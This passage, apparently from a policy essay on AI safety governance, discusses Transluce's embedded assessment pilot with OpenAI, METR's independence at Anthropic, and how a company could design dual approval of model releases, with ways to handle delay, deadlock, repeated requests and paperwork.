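Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they can see anything else. Transluce takes no payment, but it can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to redact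 other non-public information.

These terms should help outsiders judge OpenAI's evidence, but may reveal little about who decides. The resources OpenAI lists, as Mowshowitz quotes them, include models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, but not the SAG's votes or leadership's reasons. If an engineer told Apollo Research that leadership had overruled the SAG, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

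These reports may be most useful to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, and can also bring it disputes about access. Schuett points out that part-time directors depend heavily on executives for information, and Transluce gives the SSC a source that doesn't work for the chief executive.

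Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI companies' staff. Gyges is right about authority, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank supervisor works for a regulator. But METR has already disclosed in a published report how much evidence Anthropic withheld, which is a meaningful check on what the company can say in public, though a much weaker one on what it can release.

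### Delay, deadlock and paperwork

The most common complaint about a combined design will probably be that it takes too long. The officer and the committee can avoid some of the delay by reading the file at the same time. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the work on risk before the final training run, when there is no release date to meet. Decisions also have to wait when an approver is absent, but giving each of the two approvers a deputy would cut the share of days when this happens from 23% to about 3%. In an emergency, one person should be able to stop the model alone and explain afterwards.

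A deadlock over a release can deprive people of a safe and useful model for months, and the chief executive may look for a more agreeable officer. During a deadlock over training, the run should pause until somebody settles the dispute. An appeal to the board can end either kind of deadlock if the board meets within days.

The company also needs to limit repeated requests. If a chief executive could ask the officer about the same unsafe model three times, and the officer judged it afresh each time, there would be about a two-in-three chance of the officer approving it at least once. A second request should therefore require new evidence, such as the results of the full test on Kestrel's fix.

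The objection about paperwork is harder to answer, because every extra signature makes it less obvious who decided. TSB collected many approvals and attestations for its computer migration, yet nobody was clearly responsible for the decision to test only one data centre. Kestrel's company could reduce this problem by having each person sign for something different. The head of testing could confirm that the fix had passed the full test, the officer could confirm that the remaining risk was within the company's limit, and the chief executive could confirm that the company would launch.

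But dual approval would be weaker if the chief executive considered only whether the launch is worthwhile. The officer would then be the only one of the two checking for danger, and the share of unsafe models released would rise from 9% back to 30%. The chief executive should also have to read the dissents and sign that the risk is acceptable.

A company that signs the EU code must describe to the EU's AI Office how it decided to proceed with a model, including whether outside assessors influenced the decision. The public may get only a summary, so a regulator may be able to find out who approved Kestrel even if the model's users can't.
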